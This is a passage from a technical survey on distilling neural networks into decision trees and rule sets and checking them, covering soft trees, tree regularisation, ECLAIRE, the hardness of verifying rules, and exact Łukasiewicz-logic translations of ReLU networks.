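Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used trees that gradient descent can train. Each node i has a weight vector w_i and a bias b_i, and sends an input x to the right with probability

p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i · x + b_i)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The number β controls how sharp the decision is. For example, a node with weights (1, −1) and bias −1 matches the class boundary of the example network. At (3, 1) the weighted sum is 1, so the input goes right with probability 0.73 if β = 1 and 0.993 if β = 5.

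Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf. Every leaf stores one fixed set of class probabilities. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots" because they give the same answer regardless of the input. Training adjusts all the nodes and leaves together to reduce

L = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓ,k,

where P_ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ, Q_ℓ,k is that leaf's probability for class k, and T_k is the target. The published formula takes a further logarithm of the double sum, which is impossible because the sum is negative, but the accompanying description matches the version above. For distillation, the targets combine the true labels with the network's predicted probabilities. A second term encourages each node to use both of its branches, since training otherwise tended to get stuck with all inputs going one way.

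Frosst and Hinton predict from only the leaf with the highest probability, so that the tests on one path explain the result. Averaging over all leaves was slightly more accurate, but then every node in the tree contributes to the explanation. Even the single path can be misleading. Suppose the root sends an input right with probability 0.6, and the two leaves there are equally likely, at 0.3 each. If one leaf on the left receives 90% of the remaining 0.4, its probability is 0.36, so the prediction comes from that leaf even though the root gave the right branch a higher probability.

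The table compares test accuracies. The trees have depth 8, except for the Letter data, where they have depth 9:

| Data | Neural network | Distilled tree | Tree trained on labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Connect Four | not given | 80.60% | 78.63% |
| Letter | 95.9% (ensemble) | 81.0% | 78.0% |

Distillation closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the network on MNIST. Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, meaning how often the tree and the network agree, but the two models' accuracies limit it. On MNIST, the distilled tree and the network must agree on 96.0% to 97.6% of test images. On Letter they can agree on at most 85.1% of test examples, so the tree is wrong about at least one in seven of the network's predictions.

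Later training methods have removed much of the accuracy advantage of distillation. The DTSemNet trees of Panda and colleagues, which need no teacher network, came within a percentage point of the distilled tree on MNIST and beat it by about eight points on Letter. The results come from separate experiments, so only the difference on Letter is large enough to mean much. It may no longer be worth imitating a network just to get an accurate tree, but accuracy is the wrong way to judge a tree meant to explain the network.

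These trees are also hard to read as lists of numbers. A tree of depth 8 on MNIST has 255 nodes with 784 weights each, or about 200,000 weights, and a single path uses 6,272 of them. When the inputs are images, it helps to display each node's weights as a picture. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node near the bottom separates 3s from 8s based on whether there is ink in the two places where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open. In a tree for Connect Four, the root separates games played near the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

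### Which inputs to query

Both the tree and its fidelity depend on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose that in the training data for the example network, x1 always equals x2, with values spread evenly from 0 to 3. The network then puts every training example in the negative class, and a tree with a single leaf imitates it perfectly on that data. TREPAN draws the two features independently, so in 22% of its random queries x1 exceeds x2 by more than 1. TREPAN would therefore add tests for inputs that never occur in the data.

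Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Those tests are unnecessary for understanding how the network treats ordinary cases, but they are needed to understand what happens if the relationship between x1 and x2 no longer holds, because the tree with one leaf would then be badly wrong.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, stay closer to the data by adding a little random noise to real examples. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each feature would almost never produce a positive case in the example above. Frosst and Hinton suggest using unlabelled data where they exist, or synthetic inputs from a generative model. None of these choices gives information about inputs far from the data.

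Queries also make no use of the network's weights. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses the network's internal values as well as its outputs. It runs in polynomial time, which is faster than the best known methods for learning trees from data or queries. However, it relies on the strong assumption that, for each path from the root, a simple linear function of the network's internal values shows whether an input satisfies the tests on that path. The result therefore applies to networks that already compute something tree-like and does not guarantee a small tree for an arbitrary ReLU network.

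### Why repeated distillation can give different trees

Tree algorithms choose one split at a time, so when two root splits are nearly tied, the choice between them can change the rest of the tree. In the example network, with inputs spread evenly over the square, the best first split on x1 and the best first split on x2 are equally good by symmetry, so random variation in the sample determines which one the algorithm chooses. The resulting trees can have similar fidelity but would lead readers to different conclusions about whether x1 or x2 matters most.

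Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by generating more inputs when a choice is close. At each node, they compare the best split so far with its rivals and estimate the probability that a fresh sample would favour one of them. If this probability is above a limit, they enlarge the sample. Going from a probability p to a limit α takes about

n(Z_α/Z_p)²

inputs, where n is the current number and Z_p is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Reducing the probability from 30% to 10% takes about six times as many inputs. An exact tie can never be settled this way, so they set a cap, usually 500,000 inputs per split.

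They tested the method on eight data sets, distilling a fixed random forest 100 times into trees with five levels of tests. The 100 runs produced between 70 and 100 different trees with one batch of generated inputs nine times the size of the training set, and between 4 and 41 with adaptive sampling. Both kinds of tree agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of cases, so the agreement rate didn't show that the ordinary trees varied more from run to run.

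The most practical example was a depression questionnaire with 88 questions. The same tree appeared in 86 of the 100 runs. A patient answers at most five questions, and the tree's predictions match the forest's about 90% of the time. Such stability requires very reliable splits, because a tree with 31 splits that each repeat with probability 0.95 comes out the same only about 20% of the time.

Stability matters most when someone wants to draw a conclusion from a particular test. To look for racial bias, Zhou and colleagues also distilled a forest that predicts reoffending, and one of the resulting tree's 15 tests was whether the defendant was African American. They attach a p-value to each node, but it shows only whether the forest's predictions vary among the people who reach that node, not whether race is the right feature to split them on.

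The sampling method does not require a random forest, so it should also work for neural networks, although these experiments did not include any. The method addresses only the variation that comes from sampling. Zhou and colleagues kept the forest fixed, and retraining it on new data could produce a different tree no matter how many queries they used.

### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

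Networks with different weights can be equally accurate, and some are easier to imitate than others. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, introduced *tree regularisation*, which favours such networks during training. It minimises

Σ_n loss(y_n, ŷ_n(W)) + λΩ(W),

where W contains all the network's weights, y_n is the true label of example n, and ŷ_n(W) is the prediction. To get Ω(W), one fits an axis-aligned tree to the network's predictions and calculates its *average path length*, the number of tests that an average training input passes through. In the two-test staircase above, 5/9 of the inputs stop after the test on x1 and the other 4/9 also take the test on x2, so the average path length is 1.44. A larger λ puts more weight on short paths.

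Gradient descent can't minimise Ω directly. A slight change to a weight usually leaves the fitted tree as it was, and when the tree does change, its path length jumps. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network to predict the path length from the weights. If Ω̂(W, ξ) is its prediction and ξ its own weights, it minimises

Σ_j (Ω(W_j) − Ω̂(W_j, ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

over a set of weight vectors W_j whose true path lengths are known. The last term keeps ξ small. Because Ω̂ is a smooth function of W, it supplies the missing gradient.

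Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Update the main network's weights to reduce the prediction error plus λΩ̂.
2. Fit a tree to the main network's current predictions, measure its average path length, and store the result with the current weights.
3. At regular intervals, retrain the second network on recent pairs of weights and path lengths, then continue with the first step.

Early in training there are few stored pairs, so Wu and colleagues add random weight vectors and weights from separately trained networks. They discard old pairs because the main network moves away from its early weights.

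The second network has a hard task, since one of the medical networks had 41,400 weights and Wu and colleagues typically trained the predictor on about 100 pairs at a time. They show that its estimates followed the true path lengths during training, but only with the extra weight vectors and regular retraining. In their tests on speech data, an epoch with retraining took 3,977 seconds instead of 2,116, but retraining only every 25 epochs brought the average down to 2,191.

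#### Results on synthetic and medical data

Wu and colleagues first used points on either side of a parabola, with some labels near the boundary reversed. Penalties on weight size gave smooth or nearly linear boundaries, and none combined short paths with high accuracy. The tree penalty gave a boundary of horizontal and vertical segments, which a small tree can follow.

Most of their other experiments used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are recurrent networks with smooth activation functions. GRUs can't be rewritten exactly as finite trees, but the penalty still applies because it depends only on the network's outputs. For each task, the table gives AUC and then average path length at one penalty strength, chosen to illustrate the trade-off. The sepsis path lengths are totals over five predicted outcomes.

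| Task | Ordinary GRU | GRU with tree penalty | Tree trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sequences | 0.934; 37.1 | 0.906; 9.1 | 0.921; 29.4 |
| Speech sounds | 0.962; 69.0 | 0.900; 28.4 | 0.867; 59.2 |
| Sepsis, need for ventilation | 0.878; 94.2 | 0.834; 48.2 | 0.851; 76.2 |
| Sepsis, death in hospital | 0.733; 94.2 | 0.723; 48.2 | 0.702; 76.2 |

The penalty shortened the paths considerably but lowered the AUC somewhat. On the sepsis data, however, a weaker penalty reduced the total path length to 61.0 and slightly raised the AUC for both outcomes. A very strong penalty reduced the length to 13.4, but the network was then barely better than chance.

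The GRU columns give the network's AUC but the path length of the tree that imitates it, so comparing them with ordinary trees needs care. The imitating tree's AUC could be lower. Its fidelity ranged from 81% to 93% across the tasks, so a doctor who followed the tree by hand would reach a different answer from the network in 7% to 19% of cases. Wu and colleagues consider trees with average paths of up to 25 tests small enough to work through by hand, though that limit seems high.

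A sepsis specialist looked at two of the trees. He found the ventilation tree sensible because it used measurements of breathing quality. The tree for death in hospital predicted a high risk for some young patients without organ failure and a low risk for some with organ failure. These predictions led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. The tree might also have imitated the network incorrectly, since fidelity for this outcome was 81%, the lowest in the published comparison.

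Wu and colleagues also combined a GRU with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that assigns each moment of a sequence to one of a few states. The GRU only corrects the hidden Markov model's predictions, and the fitted tree imitates only the correction. On the ventilation task, the combination reached an AUC of 0.88 with an average path length of 28, compared with 60 for a GRU alone. The path length is shorter partly because it leaves out the hidden Markov model, which makes every prediction when the path length is zero and which a reader still has to understand.

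With a strong penalty, the trees were fairly stable. On the synthetic task, seven of ten training runs from different random weights produced a tree with the same structure, while a weak penalty gave trees of many shapes. This is a broader test than the one by Zhou and colleagues, because it retrains the network each time. But the penalty pushes every run towards a simple tree, so the agreement doesn't indicate that ordinary networks trained on these data would work in the same way. A hospital that already uses an ordinary GRU can't explain that network with a tree from a penalised one.

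### Regional and cheaper penalties

The average path can be short even when the tree is complicated for one group. Suppose the tree needs two tests for each patient on a general ward, who make up 90% of patients, and 20 for each of the 10% in intensive care. The average is 3.8. Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, add a regional version for cases where a single tree is a poor fit. Experts first divide the inputs into meaningful groups, and each group gets its own tree. The penalty depends on the largest average path length among the groups, which is 20 here, so training would concentrate on intensive care. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) describes the aim as making the network simple in every group. The groups come from the experts' knowledge and are unrelated to activation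 regions.

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, could get the original tree penalty to work on only three of their eight data sets. They replaced it with a formula that needs no fitted tree and no second network:

λ1 Σ_l ‖W_l‖₁ + λ2 Σ_l ‖W_lᵀW_l − I‖₁.

Here W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, with one column for each unit, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The first term pushes weights towards zero, so that each unit depends on few inputs and its boundary is closer to axis-aligned. The second term pushes the units' weight vectors to have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other, so that the units do not all use the same features.

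The first layer of the example network has weight vectors (1, −1) and (1, 1). Although they are perpendicular, the first sum is 4 and the second is 2. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sums would be 2 and 0, so the penalty favours units that each use one feature. The class boundaries may still not be axis-aligned, because a later layer can combine the features.

The penalty raised fidelity most where ordinary distillation had done worst:

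| Data | Fidelity, ordinary network | Fidelity, L1-orthogonal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 81% | 92% |
| Titanic survival | 89% | 94% |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 86% | 90% |
| Iris | 96% | 99% |
| Mushrooms | 98% | 98% |
| Parabola | 96% | 95% |

On the parabola, the new penalty did not match tree regularisation's combination of accuracy and short paths. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that two features offer few combinations to choose from, and that the method works best when the true boundary is roughly axis-aligned. Where both methods worked, the new penalty was 30 to 73 times faster. For example, training on the breast-cancer data took about 6 seconds instead of 471.

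Trees with high fidelity to their networks still varied between training runs. On the hospital data, Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks with the same penalty but different random initial weights. At one setting, each tree agreed with its own network on about 98% of test examples, but all ten trees agreed with one another on only 59%. This was possible because the networks themselves differed, so a tree that describes one network well can still be a poor guide to the data or to another network.

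The mushroom data showed that a tree can also be too small. Under a strong penalty, the tree tested only whether the mushroom had no odour, and the network's AUC was 0.88. Schaaf and colleagues considered a larger tree, with an average path length of 6.1, more informative because it showed how several features combine. They judged this by inspecting the trees, and they recommended user studies.

### A tree over learned features

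A small tree works poorly on images because a single pixel means very little. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces only the network's last layer with a tree, producing a *neural-backed decision tree*. The earlier layers turn an image into a vector h of learned features, which the tree uses to choose a class.

The network's last layer has a weight vector for each class, and the network ordinarily predicts the class whose vector has the largest inner product with h. Wan and colleagues build the tree from these vectors. They pair classes with similar vectors, then group the pairs, and continue until one group contains every class. Each group's vector is the average of its classes' vectors. At each node, a softmax over the children's inner products with h gives each child a probability. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path from the root.

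Fine-tuning, or retraining where possible, then adds a second error term based on these class probabilities. This makes the network better at the broad choices near the root. The table shows accuracy for one network, ResNet18, on three sets of small images:

| Data | Original network | Ordinary tree on its features | Neural-backed tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 10 classes | 94.97% | 93.97% | 94.82% |
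| CIFAR100, 100 classes | 75.92% | 64.45% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 64.13% | 52.09% | 64.23% |

On ImageNet, with a different network, the neural-backed tree reached 76.60% accuracy and the original network 77.23%. Accuracy therefore drops very little with the change, and sometimes improves. This is partly because the method picks the class with the highest path probability, so a confident choice lower in the tree can outweigh an uncertain one at the root, as in a soft decision tree.

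The tree explains how the network narrows down the class, but not how it recognises anything. A node might decide between animals and vehicles by testing whether

(n1 − n2) · h > 0,

where n1 and n2 are the vectors of the two groups. This is one oblique split on h, but h is the output of all the earlier layers. A tree that tested pixels instead would also have to contain every split of those layers. In *Making decision trees accurate again*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) describe each node as containing a neural network that makes the low-level decision. Their claim in the same article that these models are "as interpretable as decision trees" therefore holds only for the choice among groups of classes.

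Even the meaning of a node is a guess, because the tree groups classes by the network's weights. A bird may end up closer to an aeroplane than to a cat because birds and aeroplanes both often appear against the sky. To name a node, Wan and colleagues search WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, for the most specific term that covers all the classes below the node. They then test the name on classes absent from training, for instance by checking whether pictures of turtles go to the "animal" side. The neural-backed tree made such choices correctly more often than the original network did, with a lead of 16 percentage points when separating carnivores from hoofed animals. This is good evidence that some nodes respond to broad categories, but it does not show which visual features they use. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, WordNet supplied names for only some of the nodes.

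## How are rules extracted from a ReLU network and checked?

Most methods learn rules from the outputs of the network or its hidden units on example inputs, so the rules only approximate the network, as do the small trees that imitate it. Proving that a rule holds for every input is a separate problem, and no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. A recent alternative turns the whole network into an exact logical formula, but the formula is not a set of if–then rules.

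### Kinds of rules

An *if–then rule* has a condition on the input and a conclusion about the output. Every path through a decision tree gives one rule, whose condition joins the tests on the path with AND. In the tree of the example network, the path to the second leaf gives

IF x1 − x2 > 0 AND x1 + x2 > 2 AND x1 > 1.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 THEN y = 2x1 − 3.

The second and fourth tests together imply the other two. Since y is positive wherever x1 > 1.5, the rule for the class is shorter:

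IF x1 + x2 > 2 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 THEN positive.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) classifies rules by the tests they use. A *propositional rule* uses only axis-aligned tests, while an *oblique rule*, like the one above, can also use oblique ones. The condition of an *M-of-N rule* is an M-of-N test like TREPAN's, but Wurm also allows "exactly M" and "at most M". Such a rule can be much shorter than the equivalent set of ordinary rules. For example, replacing "at least 5 of 10" takes 252 ordinary rules, one for each choice of five tests.

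Each input reaches exactly one leaf of a decision tree, but it may match several rules in a rule set, or none. A rule set therefore needs a way to settle conflicts, such as a vote, and a default class for inputs that match no rule.

### Reading the units or only the outputs

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a classification of extraction methods in 1995 that researchers still use. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, summarise its three categories:

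- *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and learn only from its outputs. TREPAN is an example.
- *Decompositional* methods look inside the network and use its hidden units to build the rules.
- *Eclectic* methods combine the two approaches. Many of them assume a single hidden layer or require a particular training procedure.

Exact tree conversion is a decompositional method that derives its tests from the network's weights. The two methods described next are also decompositional, but they fit rules to the hidden units' outputs on training examples, so they are no more exact than a pedagogical method. They do not require ReLUs.

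### DeepRED and the cost of substitution

Most early decompositional methods handled only one hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended the approach to deeper networks by working backwards from the output. It first grows a decision tree that predicts the class from the outputs of the last hidden layer, and turns the tree into rules. It then replaces each test in those rules with rules about the previous layer, and repeats this until every test is on an input feature.

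The example network shows why this becomes expensive. Suppose the first tree produces the rule

IF ReLU(u1) > 0.8 AND ReLU(u2) ≤ 0.5 THEN positive.

The first test is equivalent to h1 + h2 > 1.8. An axis-aligned tree can't express this sum exactly, so it might use three rules:

- h1 > 1.8
- h1 > 0.9 and h2 > 0.9
- h2 > 1.8

The second test is equivalent to h1 − h2 ≥ 0.5, for which the tree might also use three rules:

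- h1 > 0.5 and h2 ≤ 0
- h1 > 1.5 and h2 ≤ 1
- h1 > 2.5 and h2 ≤ 2

Both tests must hold, so DeepRED must combine each rule in the first list with each rule in the second, which gives nine combinations. Three of these contradict themselves. Without redundant tests, three of the remaining six rules have two tests each, and the other three have three tests each. If the next substitution replaces each test with four rules about the inputs x1 and x2, the six rules become 3 · 4² + 3 · 4³ = 240, some of them contradictory and all derived from one rule about the last hidden layer.

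A rule with k tests becomes r^k rules if each test has r replacements, so DeepRED's running time is exponential in the worst case. REM-D, a later version by Shams and colleagues, uses a better tree algorithm and less memory but combines rules the same way.

### How ECLAIRE avoids the multiplication

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid these combinations by replacing a rule's whole condition at once. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, processes each hidden layer separately:

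1. Run the training examples through the network, and learn rules that predict the network's class from the layer's outputs.
2. For each rule, label every training example "true" if it meets the rule's whole condition and "false" otherwise.
3. Fit a tree that predicts this label from the input features.
4. Turn every branch that ends in "true" into a rule for the original rule's class.

The final set contains the rules from all layers, and a majority vote among the rules that apply decides the class. For the rule about u1 and u2 above, ECLAIRE fits a single tree to x1 and x2. If five branches end in "true", that rule contributes five rules to the final set. The total number of rules is the sum of these contributions, not their product.

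With C5.0, the tree algorithm used in the experiments, the running time grows at most in proportion to d · N³ · m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the largest number of units in a layer. Growing one tree takes time proportional to N²m, and each layer can need up to N trees, one per rule. The layers don't depend on one another, so a computer can process them in parallel.

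Voting makes ECLAIRE's result harder to follow than one would expect from the number of rules. In a tree, one path explains the class, but with ECLAIRE a reader has to find all the rules that apply to an input and count their votes.

### What the experiments found

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on a laptop, with a limit of six hours per experiment. They used a version of DeepRED with C5.0 in place of the original tree algorithm, which they describe as an improvement. The pedagogical baseline also used C5.0, trained on the input features and the network's predicted classes. Each cell of the table gives fidelity, number of rules and running time, averaged over five splits of the data:

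| Task | Pedagogical C5.0 | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with eight irrelevant features | 53.0%; 1; 0.2 s | 88.1%; 9,150; 391 s | 91.4%; 87; 4 s |
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 93.0%; 22; 21 s | 92.3%; 4,141; 329 s | 94.7%; 48; 61 s |
| Breast cancer, histological subtype | 89.3%; 13; 17 s | 89.3%; 599; 523 s | 89.4%; 30; 54 s |
| MAGIC, particle physics | 85.4%; 58; 3 s | 81.0%; 5,143; 708 s | 87.4%; 396; 58 s |
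| MiniBooNE, particle physics | 94.1%; 151; 87 s | 86.4%; 263; 3,983 s | 94.6%; 1,485; 2,931 s |
| Letter, 26 classes | 60.3%; 468; 5 s | 4.1%; 16,203; 2,849 s | 55.7%; 1,219; 473 s |

REM-D was always faster than DeepRED, and its fidelity was within one percentage point of DeepRED's on every task. ECLAIRE matched or beat both on fidelity, usually with far fewer rules. The number of rules also varied less with ECLAIRE. On XOR, its standard deviation was 16, compared with about 16,000 for DeepRED. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the difference to the combinations, because a small change in one tree multiplies through the later steps.

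DeepRED's results on the larger tasks are partly due to the time limit. It had to stop splitting the data early to finish in time, which left its accuracy on Letter at about the level of random guessing.

The comparison with the pedagogical baseline is the better test of whether reading the hidden units helps. On XOR, reading them clearly helped. The 1,000 examples have ten features between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. No single split on either of these features separates the classes, so C5.0 found no useful split and always predicted the same class. The hidden layers had combined the two features, so ECLAIRE could extract rules from their activations, though it used 87 rules for a function that needs only four. The baseline also used only the original examples, whereas TREPAN would have generated more, so a better pedagogical method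 might have narrowed the gap.

ECLAIRE's advantage was small elsewhere. On MAGIC, it gained two points of fidelity over the baseline with about seven times as many rules. On MiniBooNE, it gained half a point with about ten times as many rules and took 34 times as long. On Letter, it did worse than the baseline until the researchers added the input features as another layer to learn from, which raised its fidelity to 64.7%. On the second breast-cancer task, always predicting the majority class would be right 91.3% of the time, more often than any of the rule sets.

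One of the published figures for MiniBooNE must be wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the network is 97.9% accurate and that ECLAIRE's rules agree with it on 94.6% of inputs. The rules would then be at least 92.5% accurate, but their reported accuracy is 91.4%. The network's reported accuracy is identical to the one for the first breast-cancer task, which suggests a copying error. The fidelity results do not depend on the network's accuracy.

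### Does a rule hold for every input?

A rule can agree with the network on every test example and still be false. Take this rule for the example network:

IF x1 > 1.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.6 THEN positive.

If inputs are spread evenly over the square where both coordinates range from 0 to 3, the rule is right on 99.4% of the inputs it covers. A test on 100 random covered inputs would find no error 57% of the time. But the rule is wrong at (1.55, 0.6), where y is −0.1 and the class is negative.

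Wurm proves that deciding whether a rule holds for a ReLU network without such exceptions is *co-NP-complete*, whether the rule is propositional, oblique or M-of-N. When a rule fails, there is always a short proof that it does, but no known algorithm can efficiently decide in every case whether a rule holds.

A short proof that a rule fails consists of an activation pattern and a list of which tests in the rule are true. Once these are fixed, everything else is linear, so solving a linear program can find an input that breaks the rule. For the rule above, one such pattern has all four units on. The input must then lie in that region and satisfy x1 > 1.5, x2 ≤ 0.6 and 2x1 − 2x2 − 2 ≤ 0. One solution is (1.55, 0.6).

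To show that the problem is hard, Wurm turns a logical formula into a network much like the one in the earlier argument about the smallest equivalent tree. Inputs again stand for variables, and each clause adds up its terms and clips the sum at 1. Here, though, a variable counts as 2x − 1 and its negation as 1 − 2x, each clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so at most one of them is positive. With q clauses, the output is

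ReLU(c1 + … + cq − (q − 1)),

which equals 1 only if every clause equals 1. In that case each clause has at least one positive term, and rounding every input to 0 or 1 makes the whole formula true. The rule "IF all inputs are between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when no choice of true and false values satisfies the formula.

For example, in the formula (a or b) and (not a or not b), both clauses equal 1 at a = 1 and b = 0, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1 and the rule fails. Adding the clauses (a or not b) and (not a or b) makes the formula impossible to satisfy. The same input then gives 3 − 3 = 0, and no other input gives an output of 1 either.

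This result concerns the worst case, in which the number of inputs grows with the formula. For a network with few inputs, one can check a rule in every activation region, as in the example network. *Branch and bound* can often check a rule without listing all the regions. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use an existing branch-and-bound method to check whether a network's output always stays between 0 and 1. The method divides the problem into parts by splitting the input space or by fixing a unit as on or off, and calculates a rough bound on the output for each part. If the bound rules out a violation, that part needs no further splitting.

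### Can a set of rules determine the network?

Wurm also asks two questions about rule sets that do not refer to a particular network. A set is *consistent* if at least one network obeys all its rules. It is *exhaustive* if the rules allow at most one output for every input. For a network with one input, the rules

IF x ≤ 0 THEN output = 0 and IF x ≥ 0 THEN output = 0

are both consistent and exhaustive, because only the zero function obeys them. Without the second rule, the set is still consistent but not exhaustive, since ReLU(x) would also obey it. If the second rule instead required an output of 1 for x > 0, no ReLU network could obey both, because its output can't jump. Wurm shows that such conflicts can't arise if there are gaps between the inputs that different rules cover and each rule allows at least one output. A network can then change gradually across each gap.

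Checking whether a set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules is consistent, or whether it is exhaustive, is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the co-NP-complete problems. The exception is a fourth type, the *monotonicity rule*, under which the output can't fall, or the class can't change, when the input moves in certain directions. Every constant function obeys every such rule, so a set of monotonicity rules is always consistent and never exhaustive. Both answers are therefore known without computation, but they give no information about the particular rules in the set.

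Checking whether a given network obeys a monotonicity rule is still co-NP-complete. In the example network, an input in the positive class stays there if x1 rises or x2 falls. However, raising x1 can lower the score y, which drops from −1.5 at (0, 2.5) to −1.7 at (0.2, 2.5).

Wurm shows that a finite, consistent and exhaustive set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can describe only a constant function. If a network's output is not constant, there is a small cube of inputs in which the output has a slope and each rule's condition is either true everywhere or false everywhere. A second network can be built that slightly shifts the points inside the cube, leaving its boundary in place, and then applies the first network. The second network gives different outputs at some points, but every output it gives in the cube is one the first network also gives somewhere in the cube, so it obeys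 the same rules.

The proof assumes that each rule's conclusion mentions only the output, such as "the output is between 1 and 2". A rule from an exact tree, such as "THEN y = 2x1 − 3", relates the output to the input, and eight such rules determine the example network completely. The theorem also doesn't prevent rules from determining a class. For example, "IF x1 − x2 > 1 THEN positive" and "IF x1 − x2 ≤ 1 THEN negative" together determine the class of every input. The theorem therefore limits how well ranges can describe numerical outputs, and matters less for classifiers. Wurm leaves open whether adding monotonicity rules could make a finite set determine a function that is not constant.

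### From a network to a logical formula

A ReLU network can also be expressed exactly in logic. Villani and McBurney treat each half-space test, such as x1 − x2 > 0, as a true-or-false statement, so each activation pattern is a combination of these statements. The translation is correct, but it restates the tests of the equivalent tree in logical notation.

Zhang and Bölcskei use *Łukasiewicz logic*, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

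x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1) and ¬x = 1 − x.

If x and y are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary OR, AND and NOT. Between 0 and 1 they behave differently. For instance, x ⊙ x is 0.2 when x is 0.6, so joining a statement to itself with ⊙ can change its value.

The operations are piecewise linear, so they suit ReLU networks. McNaughton proved in 1951 that formulas in this logic describe exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions with integer coefficients whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. The basic version of the method therefore requires integer weights and biases, and inputs and output between 0 and 1. The network must also be *non-degenerate*: each hidden unit must be on for some inputs, off for others and connected to a later unit, and no two units in a layer may compute the same function.

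The conversion has three steps:

1. Replace each ReLU with units whose output is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If a pre-activation t can reach 2, this takes two clipped units, one for t and one for t − 1. At t = 1.5 they output 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5.
2. Turn each clipped unit into a formula. Writing σ for the clipping function and f for the unit's pre-activation, the method removes one copy of a variable at a time with the identity σ(f) = (σ(f − x1) ⊕ x1) ⊙ σ(f − x1 + 1). If the variable has a negative weight, it first uses σ(f) = ¬σ(1 − f).
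3. Substitute the formulas of each layer into those of the next.

The example network meets the conditions after a few changes. Restrict both inputs to the range from 0 to 1, and add 1 to the output. The units z2 and u1 are then never on, so one can remove them. This leaves h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and the output 1 − ReLU(1 − h1). The formula for the first unit is x1 ⊙ ¬x2, and the second unit and the output each add a negation. The result is

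¬¬(x1 ⊙ ¬x2).

The two negations cancel, leaving x1 ⊙ ¬x2, or "x1 and not x2". At (0.9, 0.2) its value is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, the same as the network's output. A network with the single hidden unit ReLU(x1 − x2) computes this formula, so the simplification also removes a layer.

Formulas for larger networks can become very long, because each use of the identity in the second step creates two smaller problems, and the third step copies a unit's formula wherever a later formula uses it. Zhang and Bölcskei therefore keep a separate formula for each clipped unit, arranged in layers. This also preserves the network's structure, so they can recover the original network exactly, which a single combined formula would not allow. They give two networks with different layer sizes that both compute max(0, 6x − 5) for x between 0 and 1, and whose combined formulas differ only in their brackets.

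Zhang and Bölcskei also handle rational weights by adding division by whole numbers to the logic, and real weights by adding multiplication by any number from 0 to 1. With real weights, rescaling also extends the method to inputs and outputs in any bounded range.

### When two networks compute the same function

Zhang and Bölcskei's main theorem is that two non-degenerate networks compute the same function on the chosen range exactly when finitely many applications of the logic's axioms turn one network's formula into the other's. To prove this, they combine their conversion with Chang's 1950s theorem about Łukasiewicz formulas. The axioms therefore account for every difference between two such networks that compute the same function.

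Some of these differences are simple, such as listing the units of a layer in another order or doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. Others involve several layers. One axiom is

(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x.

Both sides equal the larger of x and y, but they correspond to different networks, one computing ReLU(x − y) + y and the other ReLU(y − x) + x. A formula extracted from a network, like the equivalent tree, therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes.

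The theorem guarantees that the steps exist but gives no practical way to find them. One can list everything derivable from the first formula until the second appears, but this could take an extremely long time. For ordinary true/false logic, known rewriting rules bring any two equivalent formulas to the same standard form. Zhang and Bölcskei leave open whether such rules exist for Łukasiewicz formulas. To check only whether two networks compute the same function, one can combine them into a network that outputs their difference and check whether its output is always 0. This is the kind of check that Wurm proved co-NP-complete.

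## How good is an extracted tree or rule set?

An extracted tree or rule set can disagree with the network or be too hard for people to follow. An exactly equivalent tree can have only the second problem. For any other extracted model, one has to measure the disagreement on a stated set of inputs, and the result depends heavily on the inputs chosen.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Let B(x) be the network's class for an input x, E(x) the extracted model's class and y the true label. If P is the probability under the stated distribution of inputs, then

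fidelity = P(E(x) = B(x)) and accuracy = P(E(x) = y).

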